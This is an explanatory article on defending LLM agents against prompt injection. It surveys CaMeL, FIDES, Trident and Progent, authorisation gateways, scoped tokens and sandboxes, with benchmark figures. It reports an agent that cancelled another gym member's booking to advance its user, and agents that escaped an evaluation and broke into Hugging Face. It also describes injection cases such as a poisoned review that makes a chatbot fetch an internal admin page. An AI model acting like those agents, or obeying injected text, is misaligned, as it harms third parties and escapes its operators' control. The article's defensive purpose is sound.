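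According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. CaMeL's developers showed that information can leak from it indirectly.

A later test found a much larger loss. *Trident* (2026), which introduces a competing design, reports that CaMeL completed 42.3% of AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4.1 and 46.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 82.5% and 86.6% for the same models without a defence. Again, no attack succeeded against CaMeL. The original result of 77% may be higher partly because the planner was o3, a reasoning model that is probably better at writing a whole program in advance. The later test also ended the run when a call was denied, whereas a user might have approved the call.

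Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison quotes CaMeL's developers acknowledging this burden, and says he is nervous about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

### Extensions of CaMeL

CaMeL checks one call at a time, so a long program may run until its last step before the policy blocks it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the program before it starts. It translates the program into a finite-state machine, in which each state is a point in the program, and checks the machine against rules about the whole run. The shop could require staff approval before every refund, or require that every ticket the assistant opens is eventually closed or passed to a person. If some path through the program breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model tries to repair the program. The translation assumes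 that a loop may stop after any number of passes, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe program.

Another extension covers systems in which one agent's output becomes the next agent's request. Untrusted text can then enter the second planner's prompt as though a user had typed it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an interpreter that passes values between agents with their tags attached and keeps untrusted data out of the receiving planner's instructions.

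The same split can also work for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent whose privileged model sees the screen with untrusted regions masked. A quarantined model answers questions about those regions in typed values, and the system refuses any click or keystroke aimed at a masked region.

### FIDES and the label on the conversation

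A CaMeL planner commits to a program at the start. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the planner choose each step after the last one has finished, as an ordinary agent does. FIDES uses information-flow control, which labels data by trust or secrecy and carries the labels along with the data so that the system can check what an action was based on.

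The simplest version has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. The operation ⊔ gives the label of anything made from two inputs:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U.

The conversation in the planner's prompt has its own label, which combines the labels of everything in it. A policy can then require the label T for any call with serious consequences.

When the staff member types a request, the conversation is labeled T and the planner may issue refunds. Putting the ticket's text into the prompt would change the label to T ⊔ U = U, and the policy would block refunds for the rest of the session. This is Biba's rule, and it would make the assistant as useless as before. FIDES therefore hides the ticket's text in a variable and leaves the conversation at T. It hides only fields that would lower the label, so the planner can still read a trusted date or sender address. The planner can pass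 the variable to a tool, and a policy can require that the decision to send mail and the recipient both be trusted while allowing untrusted text in the body.

A planner that needs to know what a variable contains can open it, which lowers the conversation's label to U, or have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents in a fixed form, such as yes or no. FIDES records the form in the answer's label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted sentence. Separate secrecy labels list who may read each piece of data. When data is combined, only readers on every list may read the result, as in the example of Ben's order.

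Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. With the policy checks turned off, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES, whose planner was free to open any variable and carry on. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either planner. The benefit of hiding text was that more work got done under the checks:

| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
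|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary planner with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse on travel partly because GPT-4o struggled with the variables. The policies also allow many travel tools even after the planner has read untrusted text, so they did not hold the ordinary planner back. FIDES's travel score rose to 68% with o1, a stronger model. Costa and colleagues did not enforce fixed answer forms in the tested version, since few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

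### Simpler patterns

Many applications don't need a custom interpreter or a system of labels. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They include Willison's two models and CaMeL's approach of writing a program first. The table below describes the other four, with examples adapted to the shop.

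| Pattern | How it works | Example | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results | A chatbot offers a link to the last order or to the password page | Get the wrong item from the list, by writing to the chatbot directly |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of calls before it reads any results | Read the ticket, then mail its sender | Change what the calls contain, such as the text of the mail |
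| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and the application combines the answers | One model per ticket reports whether it concerns a late parcel | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own ticket |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | A customer's plea for a discount becomes a price lookup, and the reply is written without the plea | Influence the query |

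All of these restrict what the agent can be used for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this unavoidable because they think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees.

### When the text has to decide

The main objection to all these designs is that people often want untrusted text to determine what happens. A manager who tells an assistant to deal with the morning's tickets can't say in advance which services the assistant will need. Costa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads three emails and creates a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting.

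*Trident* distinguishes requests by how much they leave for outside content to decide. "Tell Jane I'll be 15 minutes late" leaves nothing. "Finish the pending tasks in Jane's email about the buffet" specifies the email's sender and topic, but not the tasks. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only whose email to read, and for such a request no policy can always distinguish what the user wanted from what an attacker added.

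Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) judged in their survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, that 34 of 41 published defences could not handle tasks that depend on what the agent reads, at least without a person's help. In these tasks, the text may have to supply the name of a tool, an argument, the answer to a condition or the figures for a calculation, or the user may have told the agent to follow instructions in a file. Wang and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks hide the problem because the user's request fully specifies their tasks. Costa and colleagues classify only 20 of the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark as depending on what the agent reads.

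*Trident* includes a benchmark, ReplanInject, designed to expose this weakness. In 43 of its 45 tasks, part of the plan depends on the same content that carries the injection. The figures below are for runs under attack. The last two columns show the results if the user approves every request, which is the worst case for a defence that relies on user approval.

| Design | Tasks completed, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed, Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks succeeding, GPT-4.1 | Attacks succeeding, Sonnet 4.5 |
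|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 75.2% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 64.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% |

CaMeL and FIDES stopped almost every attack, but they also prevented almost every task from being completed. In 574 of 1,215 CaMeL runs with GPT-4.1, the policy denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker because the call depended on untrusted data. Wang and colleagues had counted FIDES among the seven defences that can handle such tasks, which seems generous unless a person is there to approve calls. The benchmark is deliberately hard and comes from the developers of a rival design. They also chose older models, because the newest ones resist the attacks in such benchmarks without any defence.

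### Letting a little through

One option is to give the planner a small fact about the untrusted text instead of the text itself. In FIDES, for example, a quarantined model answers yes or no to whether an email asks for a meeting. If the answer is yes, it extracts the date and participants into the fields of a calendar event, which the planner passes on without seeing them. An attacker can still add a false meeting to the calendar, but can't make the planner do anything else.

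Trident measures in bits how much information gets through. An answer with *n* possible values can carry log₂ *n* bits, so a yes or no counts as one bit and a choice among three suppliers as about 1.58. Trident also counts one bit whenever the success or failure of a step could reveal something about hidden data. An administrator sets a limit on the total in advance. Trident's developers proved, and checked by computer, that with a limit of *b* bits an attacker can steer the agent into at most 2ᵇ different sequences of visible actions, if the request, random choices and user responses stay the same.

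The bound is sound but loose. A typical ReplanInject run used at least 24 bits, enough to select among about 17 million sequences, and even one bit is enough for fraud if it controls whether a refund is paid. In their main tests, the developers set the budgets too high to ever take effect, so the protection came from hiding the text, from approvals, and from policies that a third model writes before anything untrusted arrives.

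The policies are probably the most useful part for the shop. In *Trident*'s example, a caterer's email asks for payment. The email can determine which of three known suppliers gets paid, but the account number must come from that supplier's record, so an injected change of bank details fails. A cap also limits the amount. At the shop, the same approach would let a ticket trigger a refund only to the card that paid for the order.

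*Twin Agent* (2026) proposes a less rigid channel. The agent that reads untrusted text sends the acting agent a restricted hint containing only what the acting agent needs for its next decision. This gives an attacker less room to influence the acting agent than a full summary would, though the protection depends on how tightly the system restricts the hint.

### Asking a person

User approval is the other common response, and it accounts for FIDES's increase from 3.3% to 75.2% with Sonnet 4.5. If users had rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, no ReplanInject attack would have succeeded against either FIDES with approvals or Trident.

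That condition is hard to meet. Trident requested approval about once per run, and only 5.7% to 8.8% of its requests showed the attacker's call, even though every run contained an attack. Malicious requests would be even rarer at the shop, where most tickets are harmless. When the content determines which actions to take, a malicious request also looks like another item on the customer's list.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a system that extends FIDES to reduce the number of approval requests. Prudentia tells the planner which labels and policies apply, so that it can avoid steps that would need approval. It can also ask the user to endorse data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions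 than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any intervention.

Endorsement makes security depend more on a single decision. Once the user has endorsed the email, the planner treats all of it as trusted, including anything the user overlooked. Kolluri and colleagues counted interventions in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would approve, so their figures measure the effort saved, not the risk of endorsing a poisoned email.

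### Who assigns the labels

In any design that tracks trust, someone must first decide which inputs are trusted. If they label an input wrongly, none of the later checks will catch the error, because they all rely on that label. A familiar example, which Willison raised in his original proposal, is text that a user has been tricked into pasting.

Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. If the shop's developer adds the courier's parcel tracker and forgets to label its output, the planner will treat the courier's text like a request from staff. Trident treats unlabelled sources as untrusted, so the same mistake would lead to extra approval requests or failed tasks.

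The published tests probably make labelling look easier than it is. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Developers of real applications don't have a list of where attacks will appear. The difficulty shows in one banking task, where the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent noticed a large payment and changed the password without opening the untrusted description. The policy allowed this because the amount counted as trusted, even though the sender of a payment chooses its amount.

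Trust can also change during a task. *Trident* points out that when an agent searches emails by their text, an attacker can influence which email comes back, so even a sender address that the mail server recorded correctly is untrusted in the search result. The agent in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* stops trusting a terminal window once a command run there prints text the user didn't write, such as a downloaded page.

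The shop's order database contains untrusted text, because customers type the delivery notes stored there. If a developer labels the whole database as trusted because only the shop's own software writes to it, any customer can send text to the planner through a delivery note.

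## How does a check in front of a service decide which calls to allow?

Labels on data help to show whether an attacker could have influenced a call, but not whether a customer is entitled to a refund on a particular order. Narisetty and colleagues argue that prompt injection in an agent with tools is an authorisation problem, because the damage comes from what the agent does rather than what it writes.

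A gateway is a program between the agent and its backend services that decides which tool calls go through. It treats every call as a request from an untrusted party, even though the call comes from the company's own agent. Web developers already treat browsers this way, so a shop's server doesn't accept a price of zero just because the customer's browser sent it.

### What a gateway can inspect

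Suppose the assistant is working on ticket 4821 and asks to refund order 7306, which cost £40. A gateway could check five things:

| What it checks | Where the information comes from | Rule for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | The model's call | This task may use the refund tool |
| Arguments | The model's call | The order number is 7306 |
| User | The login session | This staff member may issue refunds |
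| Owner of the resource | The order database | The order belongs to the customer who filed the ticket |
| Amount and rate | Payment records | Refunds on this order never total more than £40 |

A misled model controls the tool name and the arguments, so the check has to find out who the user is and what they own from the login session and the ownership records, which don't depend on the text of the ticket. If the refund tool had a "requested by" argument, the model could fill in a manager's name.

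The check needs to limit the total refunded on an order as well as the amount of each call. Otherwise, ten refunds of £40 on the same order would each pass a rule that allowed up to £40.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, similarly recommends that every permission specify a principal (the person or agent the action is for), an action, a resource and a condition (CoSAI, 2026). A rule that specified only the action, such as "the assistant may issue refunds", would let a poisoned ticket trigger a refund on any order in the shop.

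The gateway also has to check every call when it happens. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from four other countries, describes an invented scenario similar to the shop's. An organisation's agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. The organisation adds an outside scheduling component, gives it broad access at start-up and never reviews that access. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent keeps relying on its stored approvals, the attacker can use account functions that should need a fresh check each time, and from there reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

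### How Progent checks a call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a gateway with its own small rule language. A policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare numbers, test whether a value is on a list or match text against a pattern. In plain words, a rule for the refund service might be:

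*Allow a refund if the order number is 7306 and the amount is £40 or less.*

When the agent calls a tool, Progent collects the rules for that tool and checks the ones that forbid calls first. The first rule whose conditions the call meets decides the outcome. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call. With only the rule above, a refund of £400 fails because it doesn't meet the condition, and an email fails because the policy has no rule for the email tool. Ordinary code makes this decision, so the same call and policy always give the same result, however convincing the ticket was.

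When Progent blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message to the model. In tests, Shi and colleagues had it return a message that explained the refusal and repeated the user's original request, so that a misled agent could resume that task.

The language can't express some of the checks in the table. Its conditions can refer only to fixed values and the arguments of the current call, so a rule can't look up who owns order 7306 or add up earlier refunds. Something has to write the right order number and price into the rule beforehand, and the payment service still has to track the refund total.

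Progent can run in two modes. In library mode, developers wrap the agent's tools with a few lines of code. In proxy mode, a user redirects the agent's connections to its model and MCP servers through Progent's proxy. This requires no change to the agent's code and could work even with a closed product. But the proxy can't check a built-in tool that doesn't go through an MCP server, such as a coding agent's own command runner. For an agent with such tools, proxy mode is therefore not a reference monitor, which must check every access.

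### Policies that a model writes

Developers can't write a separate policy for every request a staff member might type, so Progent has a language model write them. The model receives the user's request and the list of tools before the assistant has read anything else. For the request "handle ticket 4821 and refund the order if the parcel is lost", the first policy might let the assistant read that ticket, look up any order and refund any order up to £100.

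The model can revise the policy as the agent learns more, but this is risky because a tool result may contain an injection. In Progent, after a tool call, a model first decides whether the result could affect the policy, without seeing the result. A model reads the result and proposes a new policy only if the answer is yes.

Progent then compares the two policies using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ is a narrowing if

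A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and Progent applies it automatically. If P′ would allow even one call that P blocks, it is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

At the shop, the order lookup returns a price of £40, and the model narrows the refund rule to order 7306 and £40, which takes effect at once. If the hidden instructions in the ticket lead the model to add permission to email a stranger, the solver identifies the change as an expansion of the model's permissions, and a person can refuse it.

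The guarantee depends on the first policy. That policy allowed a refund on any order up to £100, so a poisoned ticket could lead the model to narrow the rule to the wrong order. The solver would accept the change because the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. The first policy could also be wrong. Shi and colleagues treat the list of tools as trusted, but at the shop that list would include the courier's description of its parcel tracker.

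A company can add fixed policies that take precedence over those the model writes for each task. If the shop forbids all refunds above £100, no task's policy can allow one. Permissions in a fixed policy also take precedence, so if the shop always allows order lookups, the policy for ticket 4821 can't limit them to one order.

Fixed policies need careful writing. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which reviews Progent among other defences, calls writing policies by hand error-prone and notes that the guarantees depend on the policies being correct and complete.

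### What Progent stopped

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which also places injections in tool results, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a user who agrees to everything. That is a harsh assumption about the user, but it also means the solver's check blocked nothing. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and revised policies, and is little evidence about monotonic confinement. When the researchers allowed no revisions to the first policy, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Refusing all expansions gave better security than approving them all.

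No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. But the researchers assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject any attempt to add a malicious address. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer would not have had much to check. The shop's staff might see more expansions, since a request like "deal with the morning's tickets" gives little detail on which to base the first policy.

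Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved an attacker's tool whose name and description closely resembled a legitimate tool's. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two apart without knowing which tools to trust. When they wrote the rules by hand, the attacks' success rate fell to zero.

A comparison of Progent with a simpler filter shows why arguments matter. The filter has a model choose the tools a task needs and removes the others, but it doesn't limit how the agent uses the rest. It let more attacks through than Progent did and also prevented more legitimate work. Allowlists that check only a command's name have failed in a similar way, because the arguments can change what a command does.

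Progent also helped models that were already fairly robust. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. Attacks that tried to get the policy model to permit the attacker's tools raised the rate only slightly. In an independent test on a smaller model, Narisetty and colleagues found that the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%.

Progent does not address attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, because booking a hotel was the task. A check on the call would also not catch the false refund claim described earlier.

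### An allowlist in the prompt

To save time, a developer might skip the gateway and put the rules in the model's instructions. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) tested this in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, a study of old web vulnerabilities that attackers can now reach through a language model. They argue that the vulnerability usually exists already, in a component that accepts input with too few checks, and that the model gives the attacker a way to influence that component.

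One experiment concerned server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests to places the outsider can't reach. It used TicketOracle, a concert website built for the experiment, with a chatbot whose only tool fetched web addresses from the server. An administrative interface on the same machine accepted connections only from that machine, so the chatbot's tool could open it even though outsiders couldn't.

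In the direct attacks, the researchers typed requests into the chat to find out which services were running, read user records and delete accounts. They tried each of four attacks ten times on each of seven models. In the indirect attack, they planted instructions in a concert review, which the chatbot read when an innocent user asked about the concert.

| Model | Direct attacks, no allowlist | Indirect attack, no allowlist | Indirect attack, allowlist in prompt |
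|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 of 40 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The researchers then added a list of permitted addresses to the prompt and told the model to refuse all others. This stopped every direct attack on all seven models. It also protected GPT-oss against the indirect attack, but Llama fetched the forbidden address and reported the contents every time.

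The allowlist failed in all ten attempts on Llama, an older model, when the attacker's text posed as an update to the list. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the allowlist made matters worse for Llama, because successful attacks rose from six to ten. That may be true, but they had also changed the attack. The review used against the allowlist contained a false notice that the list had been extended, and this new wording could explain the rise. The ten attempts also took place in a single conversation, where each answer can influence the next.

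They also write that the allowlist catches bad addresses before the model's reasoning can act on them. But in this experiment the list was part of the prompt, so only the model could apply it. The false notice in the review and the developer's list reached the model through the same channel. If the list had been in the code of the fetching tool, the review could not have changed it.

The researchers did not try to optimise their attacks against particular models, and the open administrative interface was just as exposed behind Claude Opus 4.6 as behind Llama. These are reasons not to rely on the model alone, though a developer would probably be tempted to, because two models resisted every attack.

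### Checks inside the service

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian consider checks in the application's own code the most important protection, because they don't depend on how the model behaves. For TicketOracle, they recommend that the model supply only a concert's identifier and that the application build the web address itself. Before sending a request, the application should refuse any destination that leads to the server's own machine or private network, including through a redirect. The administrative interface should also require a login instead of accepting any request that comes from the right machine.

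Parameterised queries don't protect a database when the model writes the whole query, so the database needs other limits too. If the shop wants its assistant to answer open-ended questions about sales, it can give the assistant a read-only role, so that the database rejects any attempt to change or delete a record. The shop can also restrict the role to certain tables, and have a program parse each query and reject forbidden operations before the database runs it.

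Parameterised queries and a read-only role do not stop an assistant from reading the wrong customer's record, because the lookup is still a valid read. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a publicly documented case in which a company's chatbot looked up orders by number. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, and the service did not check who was asking or how many orders they requested. An outsider obtained other customers' email and delivery addresses by asking for them in ordinary language.

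The remedy is to look for the order only among those the person may see. At the shop, the developer could write a fixed query that the model can't alter:

```
SELECT status, price FROM orders
WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?
```

The model supplies the order number, and the application adds the customer's identifier from the account that filed the ticket. If a poisoned ticket causes the model to supply Ben's order number, the database finds no row that matches both values and returns nothing.

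The assistant works for a staff member, who may see every order, so a check against the staff member's rights would allow a request for Ben's order. The query must instead use the rights of the customer who sent the email, following the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it reads. The shop must also verify who that customer is, because an attacker can pretend to be Ben if the shop relies only on the email's sender address.

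These checks make the application less flexible. A developer has to write a fixed query for each routine job, and the query can't answer questions the developer didn't anticipate. A support desk that mostly looks up parcels and refunds needs fairly few of these queries.

### The gym booking

A case from Australia in August 2026 shows the difference between reaching a service and having authority over a particular record in it. A man named Andrew had asked an OpenClaw agent to book gym classes, and it found a way to book further ahead than the gym allowed. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move to the top. In *AI Genie in the Wild*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the agent's reply, which said that it had tried cancelling the first person's place and that "it actually went through". The cancellation moved Andrew up to third.

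He asked the agent to reverse the cancellation. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent replied that it could not add the person back.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treats this case as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its goal by a route the user did not intend. It was not prompt injection, since nobody had planted instructions for the agent to find. However, an injected agent could have used the same flaw, as could anyone who knew how to send requests to the booking system.

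Andrew's agent needed access to the gym's booking system. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that nothing in the system prevented one user from cancelling another's reservation. CoSAI concludes that no isolation boundary would have stopped the agent, because its authority limited which function it could call but not whose reservation it could cancel. A network filter that allowed the gym's address would have let the cancellation through along with the bookings.

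The gym could have prevented it by checking that the logged-in user owned the reservation. A gateway on Andrew's side might also have helped, if its rules had limited cancellations to his own bookings, but it would have protected the other members only from Andrew's agent. Only the gym can enforce the rule for everyone who uses the system.

The details call for some caution because much of the story comes from Andrew's account and the agent's messages, and Information Age notes that he works for a company that sells AI products. The flaw itself was a missing ownership check, which Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe as one of the most common vulnerabilities in web applications.

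Such a flaw can go unnoticed for years when customers only use the buttons on a website, since no button cancels a stranger's booking. An agent can call the underlying functions directly and try other identifiers. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore advises organisations with online services to expect agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities quickly and on a large scale.

### Credentials that carry the limits

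A service can check ownership only if it knows whom a call is for. If the application uses its own credentials for every call, the service can't tell. Shared credentials also make misuse harder to find afterwards. In another invented scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker approves payments through a procurement agent with excessive privileges, and the logs look legitimate because they record a trusted agent doing its job.

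Alternatively, the application can issue a new credential for each task. For ticket 4821, it could create a signed token that identifies the assistant, the staff member and the customer. The token would let the assistant read that customer's orders and refund up to £40 on order 7306, and it would expire after ten minutes. The order and payment services would check the token's signature and limits on every call. The model never needs to see the token, because the application or a proxy can attach it after the model has written the call.

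If a token is tied to one customer, a misled assistant can't use it to reach other customers' orders. Tying the token to one task also stops an assistant that is answering a delivery question from issuing refunds. The expiry time mainly limits how long a stolen token can be used. In July 2026, agents that had escaped an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A fixed database password and a reusable network key made the damage worse. CoSAI cites this break-in and recommends generating secrets for each task and revoking them when the task ends.

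A short token lifetime helps much less when an assistant is misled while it holds a valid one, because a fraudulent refund takes a second. The limits on customer, action and amount have to contain that damage.

Authority becomes harder to control when agents delegate work. Suppose the ticket assistant passes refund requests to a separate refund agent, which has a permanent right to refund any order. A poisoned ticket could then lead the assistant, which can't issue refunds itself, to request one on Ben's order, and the refund agent would issue it under its own authority. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the refund agent as the assistant's deputy.

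To prevent this, the refund agent should act only with the authority that comes with the request. CoSAI's rule is that delegated authority must be equal to or narrower than that of the agent passing it on, in the resources it covers, the actions it permits and the conditions it sets. If A(parent) is everything the first agent may do and A(child) is everything it can delegate, then

A(child) ⊆ A(parent).

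Each agent can pass on no more authority than it holds, just as Progent requires each new policy to allow no more than the one before it. However long the chain, no agent in it can do anything that the original token did not permit. The shop can therefore use the first token to work out how much harm a ticket could cause, without predicting which agents will handle it. If authority could grow along the way, a misled agent could gain new powers by asking another agent for help.

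The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and that every delegation should have an expiry time and leave a record. An investigator can use those records to trace a suspicious refund back through the refund agent to the ticket that started it.

Older services often can't support such narrow limits. The courier might give the shop a single key that works for every parcel. CoSAI would have the system refuse to delegate in that case, which is safe but leaves the assistant unable to track anything. The shop could instead put a small program in front of the courier's service to hold the key, check the assistant's token and look up only the parcel for that order.

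Narrowing also doesn't limit the total across several agents. If the assistant gives each of two refund agents a token to pay up to £40 on order 7306, each token is within the original limit, but together they allow £80. Only the payment service handles both refunds, so it has to enforce the limit on the order.

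## What do containers, virtual machines and network filters stop?

A gateway can check a refund fairly easily because the call contains little more than an order number and an amount, but a program is much harder to check. Suppose the shop gives its assistant a code runner so staff can request, say, a chart of late parcels by month. The model writes a script that reads an export of recent tickets, looks up each parcel on the courier's server and draws the chart. If one of the tickets contains injected instructions, the model may also add code that carries them out, and no simple gateway rule would catch it.

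NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that an application can inspect a command before it runs but can't see or control any further programs the command starts. Lists of safe commands can fail in this way, and Willison (2026) describes an example, since fixed, in an agent from the data company Snowflake. The agent could run certain commands without approval, and instructions hidden in a software project led it to run malware through one of them. Willison would rather assume that a command can do anything its process has permission to do.

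A sandbox restricts which files, processes and networks the code running in it can reach, and the restrictions also cover every program that code starts.

### Which kernel handles the code's requests

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles these requests. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) distinguishes sandboxes that share the kernel of the host, the computer they run on, from those with a separate kernel. The start-up times below are approximate and come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026).

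| Sandbox | Kernel that handles system calls | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox (bubblewrap) | The host's kernel, with extra rules | 30 ms |
| Container (Docker without administrator rights) | The host's kernel | 300 ms |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | 200 ms |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | A separate Linux kernel | 100 ms |

An operating-system sandbox runs the code as a normal process on the host, and the host's kernel refuses any request that breaks the sandbox's rules. Claude Code uses Seatbelt for this on macOS. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, which starts the process with a restricted view of the computer's files and network. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex also uses Seatbelt on macOS, but on Linux it combines Landlock, which restricts access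 to files, with seccomp, which blocks chosen system calls.

These sandboxes are light because the code works with the developer's own files and installed programs. Wang and Zheng's tool, Sandlock, builds on Landlock and seccomp and starts in about 6 ms. Anthropic warns that some programs need different settings or have to run outside the sandbox. The main weakness is that only the host's kernel separates the code from the host, so a kernel bug could let the code escape. Wang and Zheng don't try to protect against such bugs.

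A container gives the code its own file system, list of processes and network connections. This hides more of the host, but the code's system calls still go to the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in small virtual machines, points out that one kernel bug therefore affects every container on the computer. Someone also has to build and update an image, the package of files and programs that the container starts from. A 300 ms wait is trivial for one long job, but an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and the waits add up.

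gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host. This kernel intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. In its guide to secure deployment, Anthropic explains that malicious code would have to exploit gVisor first, and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. The drawback is that gVisor imitates Linux, and the imitation causes problems for some build tools that depend on fine details of system calls. It also slows some operations. In a healthcare deployment that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, gVisor added 2–5 ms to each new network connection and 20–40% to sequential file reads. The model took between 500 and 3,000 ms to respond, so users would hardly have noticed.

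A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. The hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, uses processor features to isolate it from the host. If malicious code takes over the virtual machine's kernel, then to escape the virtual machine it still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or in the software that simulates devices such as disks and network cards.

An ordinary virtual machine simulates many devices that the shop's script would never use, and each could contain a flaw. Firecracker, which Amazon uses to run customers' code in its cloud, leaves out most of these devices. According to Anthropic's guide, a Firecracker machine boots in under 125 ms and adds less than 5 MiB of memory overhead. This makes it practical to start a new machine for every job.

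However, Firecracker needs the processor's virtualisation features, which aren't always available. Willison had Claude test a similar product from a cloud coding session. The session was already running inside a Firecracker virtual machine and could not start another one there, so Claude ran the tests on GitHub's servers instead.

Security engineers don't entirely agree on how to rank these options. NVIDIA's team recommends full virtualisation and regards gVisor as an intermediate measure. According to Anthropic's guide, virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor, because their security depends heavily on the hypervisor and the simulated devices.

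Developers can also put one kind of sandbox inside another. The cloud company Vercel runs customers' code in a container inside a Firecracker virtual machine. IT Brief reports that Vercel relies only on the virtual machine for security and assumes that hostile code may control both the container and the virtual machine's kernel. But a Linux kernel flaw let a guest machine read the host's memory in Vercel's live sandboxes, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026).

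Many developers use no sandbox. Fewer than 40% of the 68 coding-agent users in Prasakis's survey ran their agents in one, and their complaints included difficult installation and awkward file sharing. The survey was small and informal, and it recruited these users largely through professional and university contacts, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

### Why file limits and network limits are both needed

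A strong sandbox protects the host from the code inside it, but it doesn't protect data that the user has put in there too. Prasakis therefore treats the boundaries with the host and with the outside world as separate problems. The shop could run its script in a perfect virtual machine and still leak the whole ticket export if the script could send it anywhere.

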